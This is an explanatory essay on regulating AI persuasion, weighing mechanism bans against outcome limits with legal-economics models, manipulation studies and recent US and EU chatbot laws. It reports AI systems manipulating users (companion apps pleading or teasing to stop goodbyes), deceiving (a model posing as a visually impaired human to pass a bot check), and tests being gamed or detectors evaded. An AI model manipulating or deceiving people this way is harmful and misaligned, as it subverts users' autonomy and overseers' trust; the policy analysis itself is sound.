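# Mechanism bans versus outcome limits as ways to restrict AI persuasion

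## What it means to ban a mechanism or limit an outcome

AI persuasion is influence by an AI system on what people believe or do. Examples include a chatbot arguing for a tax policy and a companion app coaxing a lonely user into staying online. A legislature can restrict AI persuasion in two basic ways. A mechanism ban prohibits a way of influencing people, such as simulated affection or false urgency, whatever its effect in a given case. An outcome limit caps the effect or harm a system produces, whatever technique it uses. Statutes often draw on both.

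Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or romantic partners, show how far the two models can diverge. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 200 replies to a user's goodbye from each of six popular apps. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained emotional manipulation, mostly guilt and neediness. The sixth, a wellness app, produced none. In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply. On average, people stayed another 16 seconds after a polite farewell and 42 seconds after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" They stayed longest, 98 seconds, when the companion said it wanted "to say one more thing" first.

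The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) directly targets the pleading reply. If an operator knows or has grounds to think that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from answering a goodbye with "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", or otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. The duty applies whether or not the minor stays. The clause probably doesn't cover the teaser, which contains no distress or appeal for sympathy.

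A statute could instead cap the average time a goodbye reply adds, say at thirty seconds more than a neutral farewell, without banning any message. It would allow the pleading reply, which adds 26 seconds, and prohibit the teaser, which adds 82. Oregon's clause would do the opposite in both cases, setting aside that it protects minors and the experiment used adults. The thirty-second cap is arbitrary, and a cap of twenty would prohibit both replies. A cap on harm instead of time might prohibit neither, because an extra minute of chat is hard to call an injury unless the minutes accumulate.

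### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define persuasion in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) as any influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works through incentives nobody could refuse, such as a threat of violence. It includes both honest argument and trickery, and the paper separates the two.

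An AI output is rational persuasion if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulation if it is likely to have these effects by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which creates a false belief, is a type of manipulation.

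The pleading goodbye fits the definition of manipulation fairly well. The user has decided to leave, and the message stirs up guilt that pushes them to stay. Emotion alone doesn't make the message manipulative, since El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes feelings into account. A friend's real sadness, for example, might be a reason to stay a little longer. But El-Sayed and colleagues also hold that AI systems have no emotions. If so, the message also misrepresents the system as having feelings.

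These definitions depend on what an output is likely to do, not on anyone's intention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, describes manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. A statute that copied the word "deliberately", instead of using the 2024 wording, would lead to disputes over whose deliberation counts when no employee wrote the message and the model composed it on the spot.

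In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) called a statement or action manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's ability to reflect and deliberate before choosing. He defined manipulation by what the influence lacks, rather than by what it exploits, as El-Sayed and colleagues do. His definition could be very broad, since even an advertising jingle does little to engage deliberation. Sunstein (2025) offered a new definition in *Manipulation*, and his summary of that book, *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, describes manipulation as "trickery that prevents people from exercising their capacity for deliberation". "Trickery" sounds narrower. If a user knows that the companion is software but still feels guilty about leaving, the companion's message has exploited a bias, but it isn't obvious that anyone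 has tricked the user. A legislature that took its definition from the 2025 summary might therefore fail to cover some of the conduct that the Oregon statute covers.

Real conversations don't fit neatly into any of these definitions. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation "is hard to sustain in practice". They give the example of a fitness coach who, in the same session, cites solid evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client's body.

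Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong that manipulation does to a person's autonomy, whether or not anything bad follows. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what the person came to believe or do. Either can occur without the other. A user who reads the pleading message and logs off at once suffers only process harm. An AI system might cause outcome harm without manipulation if it uses good evidence to persuade someone to eat more healthily and the person goes on to develop an eating disorder. Akbulut and colleagues say that manipulation always does process harm, but they call it harmful *pro tanto*, meaning that the harm counts against the act and other considerations can still outweigh it.

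Mechanism bans mostly aim to prevent process harm, and outcome limits mostly aim to prevent outcome harm, but some forms of each do not fit this division neatly.

### The forms each model can take

To ban a mechanism, a legislature has to describe it, and the description can attach to different stages in the making of a message.

- It can name a design feature. Besides the goodbye clause, the Oregon act covers "a system of rewards or affirmations" that a companion delivers to a minor in order to maximise time spent. El-Sayed and colleagues list 37 features that a drafter could consider, from human-sounding names to pre-set defaults.
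- It can name a type of message. The pleading goodbye is one. False claims that a product is almost sold out are another, and the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban them, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).
- It can name a use of personal data, for example fitting a message to a psychological profile so that anxious people receive frightening messages. Here a ban can easily overshoot. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation itself, and a blanket prohibition would also stop an assistant from reminding a user with a history of burnout why a break is a good idea.
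- It can name a training method. A statute could forbid developers to reward a model during training for keeping users online. El-Sayed and colleagues link some flattery and false confidence to training on human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer what it learns. Since developers use the same method to make models helpful, a workable ban would probably have to specify what the training may not reward and leave the method itself alone.

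The most direct outcome limit caps the persuasive effect, meaning the average difference in opinion or behaviour between people who used the AI and a control group. Akbulut and colleagues measured effects of this kind in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model or read static information cards, and then rated the belief again. To take invented numbers, if the people who talked to the model moved 12 points on average and the card readers moved 4, the effect would be 8 points, which would breach a 5-point cap. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison measures how much more people's beliefs shift after a conversation than after slanted reading. If a law specified a different control group, the same model would have a different measured effect.

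A cap on opinion shift also treats good and bad persuasion alike. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a participant may have been swayed by either a manipulative cue or a sound argument. A limit on the share of users misled would count only people who leave the conversation believing something false, for instance that the companion is human. Someone then has to decide what is false, which is easy in that example but much harder for claims about tax policy.

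A legislature could also cap the rate of harm, such as the number of users per million who injure themselves after a companion chatbot encouraged it. According to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), California, Oregon and Washington already require operators of companion chatbots to report or publish how many times they referred users to crisis services. None of these states caps that number, and a cap would work poorly. Operators make referrals when their systems detect distress, whether or not the chatbot caused it, so an operator with better detection would look more harmful.

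The remaining option is to limit a tested capability, which means measuring before release how well a model can manipulate people when instructed to. In one arm of their studies, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues to pursue it. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive and did not direct it to use those cues. A capability limit would rest on results from the first arm. It could block a model because a customer might ask it to manipulate people, even if it would rarely do so in ordinary use.

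### Means versus ends, and rules versus standards

A mechanism ban is a legal command about means, and an outcome limit is one about ends. In discussions of these models, this distinction is often confused with the one between rules and standards, which concerns when a command gets its content. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is set before people act, while a judge or regulator decides afterwards what a standard such as "drive with reasonable care" required.

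Whether a law restricts a mechanism or an outcome is independent of whether it is precise or vague, so there are four combinations. A law allowing one guilt appeal per thousand goodbyes, for example, would contain a number but still restrict a mechanism. Akbulut and colleagues have a suitable measure for such a law, manipulative cue propensity, which is how often a model uses identifiable manipulative moves.

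| | Rule (content fixed before the act) | Standard (content filled in after the act) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism ban (means) | A list of banned features, as in the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | A general ban on manipulative design, as in Article 25 of the EU Digital Services Act |
| Outcome limit (ends) | A numerical cap, such as an average opinion shift of no more than 5 points over a control group (hypothetical) | A ban on practices that cause substantial injury, as in the US "unfairness" test |

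The Commission published the proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council has yet taken a position on it. The proposal contains nearly twenty new and fairly specific obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An earlier leaked draft contained a blacklist of ten design "traps" (Euronews, *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows*, 2026). The proposal grew out of worries about dark patterns, the design tricks that steer people on websites and in apps. It is less clear how well it suits conversational AI. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists the protection of consumers who deal with AI agents among the issues that still need careful study.

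Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law already in force, forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces "in a way that deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially undermines their ability to make free and informed decisions. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the text, which exempts practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers. The article does not list banned techniques, but it lets the Commission issue guidelines on specific practices, so the standard could become more like a rule over time.

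Article 25 isn't a pure mechanism ban, though, because effects also count. Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, points out that the act defines dark patterns as practices that impair autonomous choice "either on purpose or in effect". The relevant effect is on the person's ability to choose, which is close to what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm, and the wording doesn't require that anyone lost money or suffered other harm as a result. Article 25 therefore belongs in the top row, but as a borderline case.

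The unfairness test fits the bottom row much better. The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, set out three conditions for an unfair practice: the injury to consumers must be substantial, benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it, and consumers must not have been able reasonably to avoid it. The statute, as PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45* summarises it, also covers practices that are likely to cause such an injury, so the agency can act before the injury occurs. The pleading goodbye would be a weak case under this test, because an average of 26 extra seconds is not a substantial injury and the company would argue that users can close the app. The agency would need evidence of something worse, such as spending or compulsive use.

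Some state laws span more than one of these categories. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which like the Oregon act takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep eight "manipulative engagement techniques" away from minors. One of them is simulated distress when the user wants to leave. The bill lists specific features, but "reasonable measures" is a standard, and so is the item on "excessive praise". The bill also describes the techniques as ones "which cause" the companion to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user, and a defendant could argue that this wording requires the plaintiff to prove an effect. The duty in Oregon's act concerns only means, but an individual can sue only after losing money or property or suffering some other injury in fact, and can then recover at least $1,000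 per violation.

How well a law in any of these cells would work depends largely on evasion, verification and enforceability. Evasion is how easily a firm can comply with the wording of a law while keeping the influence the law was meant to stop, for instance by replacing the pleading goodbye with the teaser. Verification is whether someone outside the firm can establish what the system did or what effect it had. Enforceability is whether a regulator or plaintiff can afford to prove this in court, and whether the penalty is large enough to change the firm's behaviour.

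## What economics says about rules, standards, means and ends

Economists who compare forms of law start from the costs of writing a law, working out what it requires and proving that a firm has broken it. They have mostly studied the choice between rules and standards separately from the choice between means and ends.

### Paying before or after the act

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, modeled the choice between rules and standards, and later economists have extended his model. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) restates it more briefly, using water pollution as an example. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide afterwards whether a given substance was hazardous.

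The rule takes more work to write, because the government has to study the substances before it can publish the list. It is then easier to apply, since a factory manager or a judge only has to read the list. Under the standard, the manager has to investigate the chemical and guess what a court would decide, and the court may then have to investigate it again. Because a rule is easier to learn, fewer people give up harmless activities out of caution, and fewer do harm in the mistaken belief that they will get away with it.

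The government pays the cost of writing a law once, while the other costs recur with every case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, and a standard costs 10 to write and 5 per case. After *n* cases the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 10 + 5*n*. The totals are equal at *n* = 22.5, and above that the rule is cheaper. For 10 cases the rule costs 110 and the standard 60, but for 1,000 cases the rule costs 1,100 and the standard 5,010.

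A "case" here is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires. Most never reach a court, and Kaplow warns against judging how often cases arise by the number of reported decisions.

The number of cases to compare with the break-even point is probably the number of design decisions, which is much smaller than the number of conversations. People hold billions of conversations with AI systems, which would seem to put AI persuasion far above any plausible break-even point, but an operator doesn't consult a lawyer about each one. It decides once how its AI companion should handle goodbyes, and that decision governs millions of them. If 200 operators each reviewed their designs four times a year, there would be 800 cases. At the prices above, a rule would cost 900 in the first year and a standard would cost 4,010.

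Techniques also change quickly, so the government might have to keep rewriting the rule. A rule rewritten every month would cost 2,000 a year, still about half as much as the standard. The standard becomes cheaper only if the rule needs more than 32 versions a year. These numbers are made up, but they suggest that fast change alone doesn't make rules too expensive. The more serious problem is that legislatures rarely amend a statute even once a year. An old rule stays cheap to apply, but it covers some techniques it shouldn't and misses others it should cover.

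A law is over-inclusive if it covers harmless conduct and under-inclusive if it misses harmful conduct. Oregon's goodbye clause seems likely to miss the teaser that kept people online longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, which would make it under-inclusive. The word "unsolicited" prevents one kind of over-inclusion. Without it, the clause would also cover a companion that plays a hurt friend when a teenager asks to rehearse a difficult conversation.

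Kaplow argues that judges would need almost unlimited time and money to avoid both mistakes by applying standards. Lawyers often assume that standards avoid them because a judge can consider every circumstance, but nobody commissions many expert studies for a dispute over modest stakes. A rule can draw very fine distinctions, as tax codes do, while a court applying a standard may draw only crude ones, so how finely a law distinguishes conduct is a separate choice from whether it does so in advance or in court. Fine distinctions made in court also have little effect on firms' behaviour unless firms could have predicted them.

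Frequent cases justify a rule only if they are also alike. Kaplow recommends a rule for the fluids that dry cleaners throw away, because many small businesses face the same question and few could answer it alone. A rule for a chemical that hardly anyone uses may never be worth writing.

AI conversations share some persuasive tactics but differ in their details. Chatbots' replies to a user's goodbye resemble each other, and guilt and false urgency are old tactics. But a drafter would be unlikely to foresee a chatbot that learns over three weeks that a user distrusts banks, then uses this to sell them a dubious investment. Kaplow's reasoning supports rules for the recurring tactics and a standard for the rest. It also allows an exception for fraud, where detailed advance notice can help people evade the law and some uncertainty may be useful.

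Courts can gradually turn a standard into a rule by deciding cases, but Kaplow doubts that waiting for precedents is usually the best way to get a rule. Firms lack guidance in the meantime, and a single case provides only one data point, whereas a regulator could commission a study at the start. The delay matters more for AI than for most industries, because the operator may have replaced the disputed model several times by the time an appeal court rules.

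### What regulators can learn from firms

The argument for waiting is better when firms have the missing information. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator that knows how much a precaution would benefit the public but not how much it would cost each firm. Their main example is the capital that banks must hold. With a rule, the regulator has to set the requirement from its prior estimate of costs. With a standard, firms act first, so the regulator can use their actions to infer something about their costs before it settles the requirement. Firms that guessed the requirement wrong then pay to adjust.

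In one example that fits the model, with values multiplied by 100, the precaution is worth 75 to the public and costs a firm either 10 or 100. The regulator would like low-cost firms to take the precaution and high-cost firms not to, but has to set one requirement for everyone. Requiring the precaution gains 65 from each low-cost firm and loses 25 on each high-cost firm. The requirement is therefore worthwhile if the chance that a firm has low costs exceeds 25/90, or about 28%.

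For companion chatbots, the precaution might be to drop emotionally charged goodbyes, and the operator would bear the loss in usage. Operators can measure that loss by testing replies on their own users, while a regulator would have to guess. If most operators dropped these goodbyes before any ruling, the regulator could reasonably infer that the loss is small.

This works best when there are many small firms, adjustment is cheap and the regulator is very unsure about costs. A dominant firm has a reason to hide its costs, because its conduct largely determines what the regulator will conclude. Suppose the precaution usually costs 10, but adding it later costs another 70. The total of 80 exceeds the public benefit of 75, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits won't require it. The firm can foresee this, so it leaves the precaution out unless a rule announced in advance requires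 it.

Even with a single firm, a standard can sometimes do better. If adjustment costs 20 in either direction, the firm can start with the precaution in place, and the regulator can then set a lax requirement. A high-cost firm will pay 20 to drop a precaution that costs it 100, while a low-cost firm will keep one that costs it only 10, which is what the regulator wanted in each case.

Both situations exist in AI. Many operators build products on models from a few large developers. An operator can delete an instruction to plead with departing users at little cost, but retraining a model can be expensive. The analysis therefore seems to favour a standard for how operators configure their products and a rule, announced before training begins, for what developers may reward. Kotowski and colleagues also discuss a hybrid, in which a rule first removes the worst options and a standard later governs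 the choice among the rest.

Two of the model's assumptions fit persuasion badly. The model assumes that the regulator knows the public benefit, which Kotowski and colleagues concede "may be a formidable requirement" even for banks. For AI companions, the regulator would have to put a monetary value on users being able to say goodbye without being manipulated. The model also counts a firm's compliance costs as a loss to society. That is reasonable for the cost of pollution filters, but it is less clear why revenue lost from people who were trying to leave should count in the same way. A legislature that gave this revenue little weight would have less need to learn about firms' private costs, and so less reason to prefer a standard.

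### Prescribing results instead of means

Economists who study the choice between means and ends call an outcome limit a "performance standard", which is confusing because a numerical cap on outcomes is a rule in Kaplow's sense. They call a law that prescribes means a "technology", "design" or "means" standard. Most of their examples come from pollution and safety law, where the government often orders firms to install equipment. A mechanism ban forbids a method instead of requiring one, so it leaves a firm more choices, but it also regulates conduct rather than results.

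The usual argument for regulating results is that firms know their own operations better than the government does. Suppose a legislature wants two operators to halve the number of users who mistake their chatbots for people. It could require both to display a reminder every ten minutes, which would cost the first operator 8 and the second 3. The first could achieve the same reduction for 2 by giving its chatbot a less human name and voice. If the law specifies only the result, the total cost falls from 11 to 5. The operators also have a reason to look for even cheaper methods, which they wouldn't have if the reminder were compulsory.

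American governments have found this persuasive. Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, trace a preference for performance standards through presidential orders from the early 1990s to 2011. They also cite the White House budget office's view that calling something a performance standard is misleading if there is only one feasible way to meet it. An outcome limit on AI persuasion could easily have this problem. For example, if a cap on how much an AI delays users who say goodbye were so low that operators could meet it only with a plain farewell, the cap would amount to a ban on every other reply.

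Freedom to choose a method has its own costs. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) reports on a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies, where participants noted that some firms, especially small ones, would rather receive instructions than pay to find out what works. For example, an app company with five employees can delete a banned message in an afternoon, but it may not know how to lower the app's persuasive effect by three points.

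### How result-based laws differ and how they fail

Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has become the best-known critic of the general preference for regulating results. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) argues that most of the support for performance-based laws is theoretical, and that they can work badly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance. It also identifies six ways in which these laws vary, all of which matter for AI persuasion.

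- The required outcome can be more or less specific. Coglianese and Nash give the example of a railway that must keep plants beside the track from becoming a fire hazard, or must keep them at least three feet away. A chatbot law could likewise forbid operators to mislead "a significant number" of users or set the limit at 2%.
- The outcome can be close to the law's ultimate goal or far from it. A cap on self-harm is close. A cap on extra minutes of chat is further away, but an operator can count minutes more easily.
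- Regulators can determine performance by measurement or by prediction. Factories can measure smoke continuously, whereas nuclear plants rely partly on computer simulations. A persuasion experiment before release is a prediction about how a model will affect the public.
- The level can rest on how much risk is acceptable or on what known technology can achieve. A five-point cap on opinion shift might express a judgement about democracy, or it might only describe what careful developers already manage.
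- The regulated firms can differ in size and skill. A large developer can pay for a trial with thousands of participants, and most small operators cannot.
- Either the firm or the government can bear the burden of proving whether the firm complied.

The burden of proof may matter as much as the cap. Suppose the cap is 5 points and a trial finds that a model shifts opinion by 4.5, with a margin of error of 2. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 6.5, so whichever side has to prove its case will probably lose, whether that is the regulator proving a breach or the developer proving compliance. The legal scholar Lauren Willis has proposed that firms should have to prove compliance in consumer law. Putting the burden on the developer also gives it a reason to run a larger trial, which would narrow the range.

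In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, a summary of the 2017 article in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese describes several ways these laws go wrong. Some firms cheat, as Volkswagen did on emissions. Others obey the wording but neglect the purpose, which Coglianese calls "teaching to the test". A developer that knew a regulator would test its model on tax and immigration could make the model cautious on those subjects and leave it as forceful as before on everything else.

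Coglianese's "tunnel vision" doesn't require bad faith. US regulators once required child-resistant containers for medicines without specifying that adults should be able to open them. Frustrated adults left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning children. Early airbag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and the airbags that passed endangered children and smaller adults. According to a study that Bennear and Coglianese cite, New Zealand's building rules required houses to be durable and stable but didn't mention weatherproofing, and as many as tens of thousands of homes rotted.

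A cap on persuasion could produce the same kind of surprise. Developers could lower the average opinion shift by training a model to withhold good evidence, and operators could reduce time online by having a companion end conversations abruptly, even with people in distress. A second cap might close each gap, but someone has to notice the gap first, which took the medicine regulators years.

None of this shows that mechanism bans work better. Coglianese accepts that gaming and tunnel vision can occur under any type of law, and argues only that a focus on narrow targets may make them more likely. Bennear and Coglianese knew of no systematic study comparing uniform result-based laws with means-based laws on the same problem. The efficiency argument for outcome limits therefore rests mostly on theory, and the argument against them rests mostly on individual failures, so neither provides a success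 rate that could be applied to AI.

### Requiring firms to plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, add a third approach. They divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output. Laws about means apply to the acting stage, and laws about results to the output. Management-based regulation applies to the planning stage, requiring the firm to study the risks it creates and plan how to control them. Many such laws also require firms to follow the plan, keep records and submit to audits.

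Food safety shows how this works. US inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely detects microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A processor maps every stage of production, lists what could go wrong at each, and identifies the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard. It chooses its own methods and sets its own limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, then monitors the limit and corrects any breach. Inspectors can review its records and take samples. A processor that ships contaminated food still breaks the law, however good its plan.

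An operator of companion chatbots could do something similar. Its control points might include the feedback used in training, the written description of the companion's character, the replies to goodbyes and any offer of a paid upgrade. It would set a limit for each, for example on the share of replies that appeal to guilt, and sample conversations to check whether the system stays within it. The regulator would check whether the analysis was serious and whether the operator acted on it.

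Such laws differ greatly in strength. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to draw up plans for using less of them and to have a state-authorised planner certify each plan. But firms don't have to carry out the plans, and the public can't see them. The federal rules that followed the 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, are stricter. They require written operating procedures, yearly certification and a compliance audit every three years.

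The main worry about a duty to plan is that it depends on the company's motivation. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a food company has its own reasons not to poison customers, so a duty to plan partly reinforces what it already wants to do. A developer has a similar interest in finding manipulation that it never intended and that embarrasses it. A companion operator that earns more when lonely people stay online has the opposite interest, so a duty to plan might produce little more than paperwork. That paperwork is also hard to judge, because there is no settled view of what good management is. For such operators, a planning duty would probably need to be backed by some limit on means or results, as it is in food law.

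### Where each model fits

Coglianese and Lazer reduce the choice to two conditions. One is how much it costs the government to measure the results it cares about. The other is whether the regulated firms are similar to one another and use technology that stays stable over time. Applied to AI persuasion, their scheme looks like this:

| | Effects are cheap to measure | Effects are expensive to measure |
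|---|---|---|
| Firms and techniques are similar and stable | Either model can work | Mechanism ban |
| Firms and techniques vary or change quickly | Outcome limit | Management-based regulation |

Different kinds of persuasion belong in different cells of the scheme. Pleas to stay when a user says goodbye recur across companion apps and are easy to describe, but their harm is hard to measure, so they suit a mechanism ban. An outcome limit looks reasonable for users' belief that a chatbot is human, because operators can ask users what they believe and chatbots can create that belief in many ways. Dependence that builds up over months of personalised conversation is hard to measure and hard to trace to any one technique. The scheme suggests a duty to plan in that case, though the problem of motivation is also at its worst there.

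Regulators can measure some harms indirectly. For example, they can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel burned, without a detector on every chimney. If counts of manipulative cues predicted harm as reliably as fuel predicts carbon dioxide, a regulator could cap the cues and expect the harm to fall with them, so restricting the mechanism would be nearly the same as limiting the outcome. If the link is weak, a ban on cues would prohibit some harmless persuasion and miss some that is harmful.

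The choice between a rule and a standard remains open within each cell. In Kaplow's model, a rule works better where many firms face the same question, as they do with goodbyes. Kotowski and colleagues strengthen the case for a rule where a dominant developer could make its design too costly to undo before a regulator decides. Standards work better for unusual conduct and for products that many small operators can change cheaply.

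## The case for banning mechanisms

Supporters of mechanism bans argue that manipulation wrongs people even when nothing bad follows, so a law that applies only after damage occurs covers only part of the problem. They also argue that bans are more practical, because a regulator can find a technique by reading a conversation, but to establish an effect it has to study many people and work out what changed them.

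### Manipulation as a wrong in itself

El-Sayed and colleagues draw on a philosophical account in which manipulation is wrong because it doesn't engage a person's critical thinking and so fails to respect their autonomy. The law already treats some acts as wrong regardless of their consequences. In common-law countries, for example, a landowner can sue a trespasser who damages nothing.

An outcome limit can't capture this, because it allows any amount of guilt that has little effect.

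But plenty of wrongs are legal, including most lies, so the moral argument doesn't settle what a legislature should prohibit. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, a chapter of *Manipulation*, accepts a moral right against manipulation but sees serious risks of vagueness and overbreadth in making it a legal one. He would start by prohibiting the most egregious practices. He treats some manipulation as a form of theft because it takes people's money and time, for example through hidden terms or automatic enrolment in paid programmes. He thinks the law should forbid theft whether the thief uses force, lies or manipulation.

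The comparison with theft supports a narrower law than the comparison with trespass. A companion app takes something from a user when it quietly enrols them in a paid plan, but not when it makes a plea that they ignore. Flattery that the user enjoys is even harder to call theft. A legislature that followed Sunstein closely might begin with billing and cancellation, and would need a further argument to ban flattery.

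### Five reasons to target the process

El-Sayed and colleagues give five practical reasons for focusing on how AI systems persuade. They wrote for developers choosing safety measures, left government action out of scope, and meant their approach to complement existing policies on harmful outcomes. Some of their reasons support a law better than others.

Supporters of mechanism bans first argue that a chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply, and that a long conversation can shift someone's views in steps too small to notice. People who don't notice the shift won't complain, which is a good reason to act before complaints arrive. But a list of banned messages could miss these small steps, because each message may not look manipulative on its own. The argument therefore favours banning design features and training methods over banning particular phrases.

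The second reason is that people agree much more widely that manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are bad, or so El-Sayed and colleagues think. For example, an AI that persuades people to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight, so people can disagree about whether the outcome is bad. Wide agreement seems likely for gaslighting, which means making someone doubt their own sense of reality, but less clear for praise or for a frightening but accurate warning about smoking. Part of the agreement may also come from the word "manipulation", which already implies disapproval. People also agree that some outcomes are bad, such as an increase in teenage suicide. The consensus argument is strongest for political persuasion, where people agree least about what anyone should end up believing.

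Tractability is probably the best of the five arguments, because outcomes have many causes. If a teenager self-harms after months of talking to an AI companion, bullying or illness may have contributed, and a court would struggle to separate these influences. The court could much more easily check whether the companion told the teenager to keep their conversations secret. This advantage is smaller when researchers can run a randomised experiment, because random assignment separates the AI's effect from other causes. But these experiments usually last minutes or weeks, and nobody could ethically run one on self-harm.

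Checking for techniques is also difficult, because the regulator needs access to conversations and a way to sort through them. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest prompting language models to detect manipulation, but warn that a determined adversary can get past classifiers built from only a few examples. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so sorting is probably cheaper and more accurate now, but an operator can use the same models to look for wording that escapes detection.

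The fourth reason, "double impact", is that manipulation makes people worse at choosing, so preventing it should also prevent many of the bad outcomes that follow from poor choices. Experiments on whether manipulative cues change people's minds can test this causal prediction. If the link turned out to be weak, a mechanism ban would still prevent process harm but would do little to prevent outcome harm.

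Finally, El-Sayed and colleagues argued that technology companies had neglected process harms, because their policies mainly dealt with outcomes such as self-harm. That was a sensible reason for researchers to study process harms in 2024, but it gives little evidence about which kind of law works better. The argument has also weakened as states have begun to legislate against manipulative design.

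### A map of mechanisms

A ban also needs a description of what it prohibits. El-Sayed and colleagues sort persuasive mechanisms into six groups and rank them by the risk of process harm.

- Deception and lack of transparency carry a higher risk. In one case, a language model told a person that it was a visually impaired human, so that the person would solve an online test designed to keep bots out.
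- Manipulative strategies also carry a higher risk. A chatbot might tell a user that most of society would disapprove of their decision.
- Anthropomorphism, which is the appearance of human traits, carries an intermediate risk. Examples are a human name and the use of "I".
- Trust and rapport carry an intermediate risk. A chatbot can build them by flattering a user or claiming to share their interests.
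- Alteration of the choice environment carries an intermediate risk. A shopping assistant might add an unattractive third option to make one of the other two look better.
- Personalisation carries a lower risk. A chatbot might remember what a user said last week and fit its arguments to it.

The ranking reflects how likely a mechanism is to do harm in any context. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that it "is not an exact science", and they regard a complete list of mechanisms as infeasible. A legislature that wanted to start with the most egregious practices could ban only the first two groups. The intermediate groups are much harder to ban because they include things that are unavoidable in conversation. For example, politeness builds rapport, and an assistant that offers three restaurants has to put one first.

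Mechanisms also combine, as when a chatbot remembers that a user is anxious and sends them frightening messages. A drafter can ban the combination, which is precise but makes violations easy to miss, or ban the memory, which is simpler but much broader.

### New York's twelve prohibited features

New York has gone well beyond the first two groups. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, prohibits chatbot operators from providing twelve types of "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. The table's right-hand column gives the closest group in El-Sayed and colleagues' map. The act doesn't use these groups, and some matches are loose.

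| Item | Prohibited feature | Closest group |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Anthropomorphism |
| (b) | Claiming or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority | Trust and rapport |
| (c) | Giving "personal opinions" or making emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them | Anthropomorphism, manipulative strategies |
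| (d) | Flattery or sycophancy | Trust and rapport |
| (e) | Raising the user's emotions without being asked, beyond a direct response to a prompt | Trust and rapport |
| (f) | Using health or personal information that the user gave over twelve hours ago or in an earlier session | Personalisation |
| (g) | Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | Deception |
| (h) | Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, as the attorney general identifies by regulation | Open |
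| (i) | Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or substance abuse | None |
| (j) | Encouraging secrecy, self-isolation or a refusal to seek help | Manipulative strategies |
| (k) | Optimising engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails | None |
| (l) | Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | None |

Items (i) and (l) ban harmful content, and the legislature would have included them whatever it thought about persuasion. Most of the others are fairly pure mechanism bans, because the attorney general doesn't have to show that a child believed the chatbot, stayed longer or was harmed. Even "deceptive as to minors" requires only a "capacity or tendency to deceive", and the definition includes "credulous and unthinking minors".

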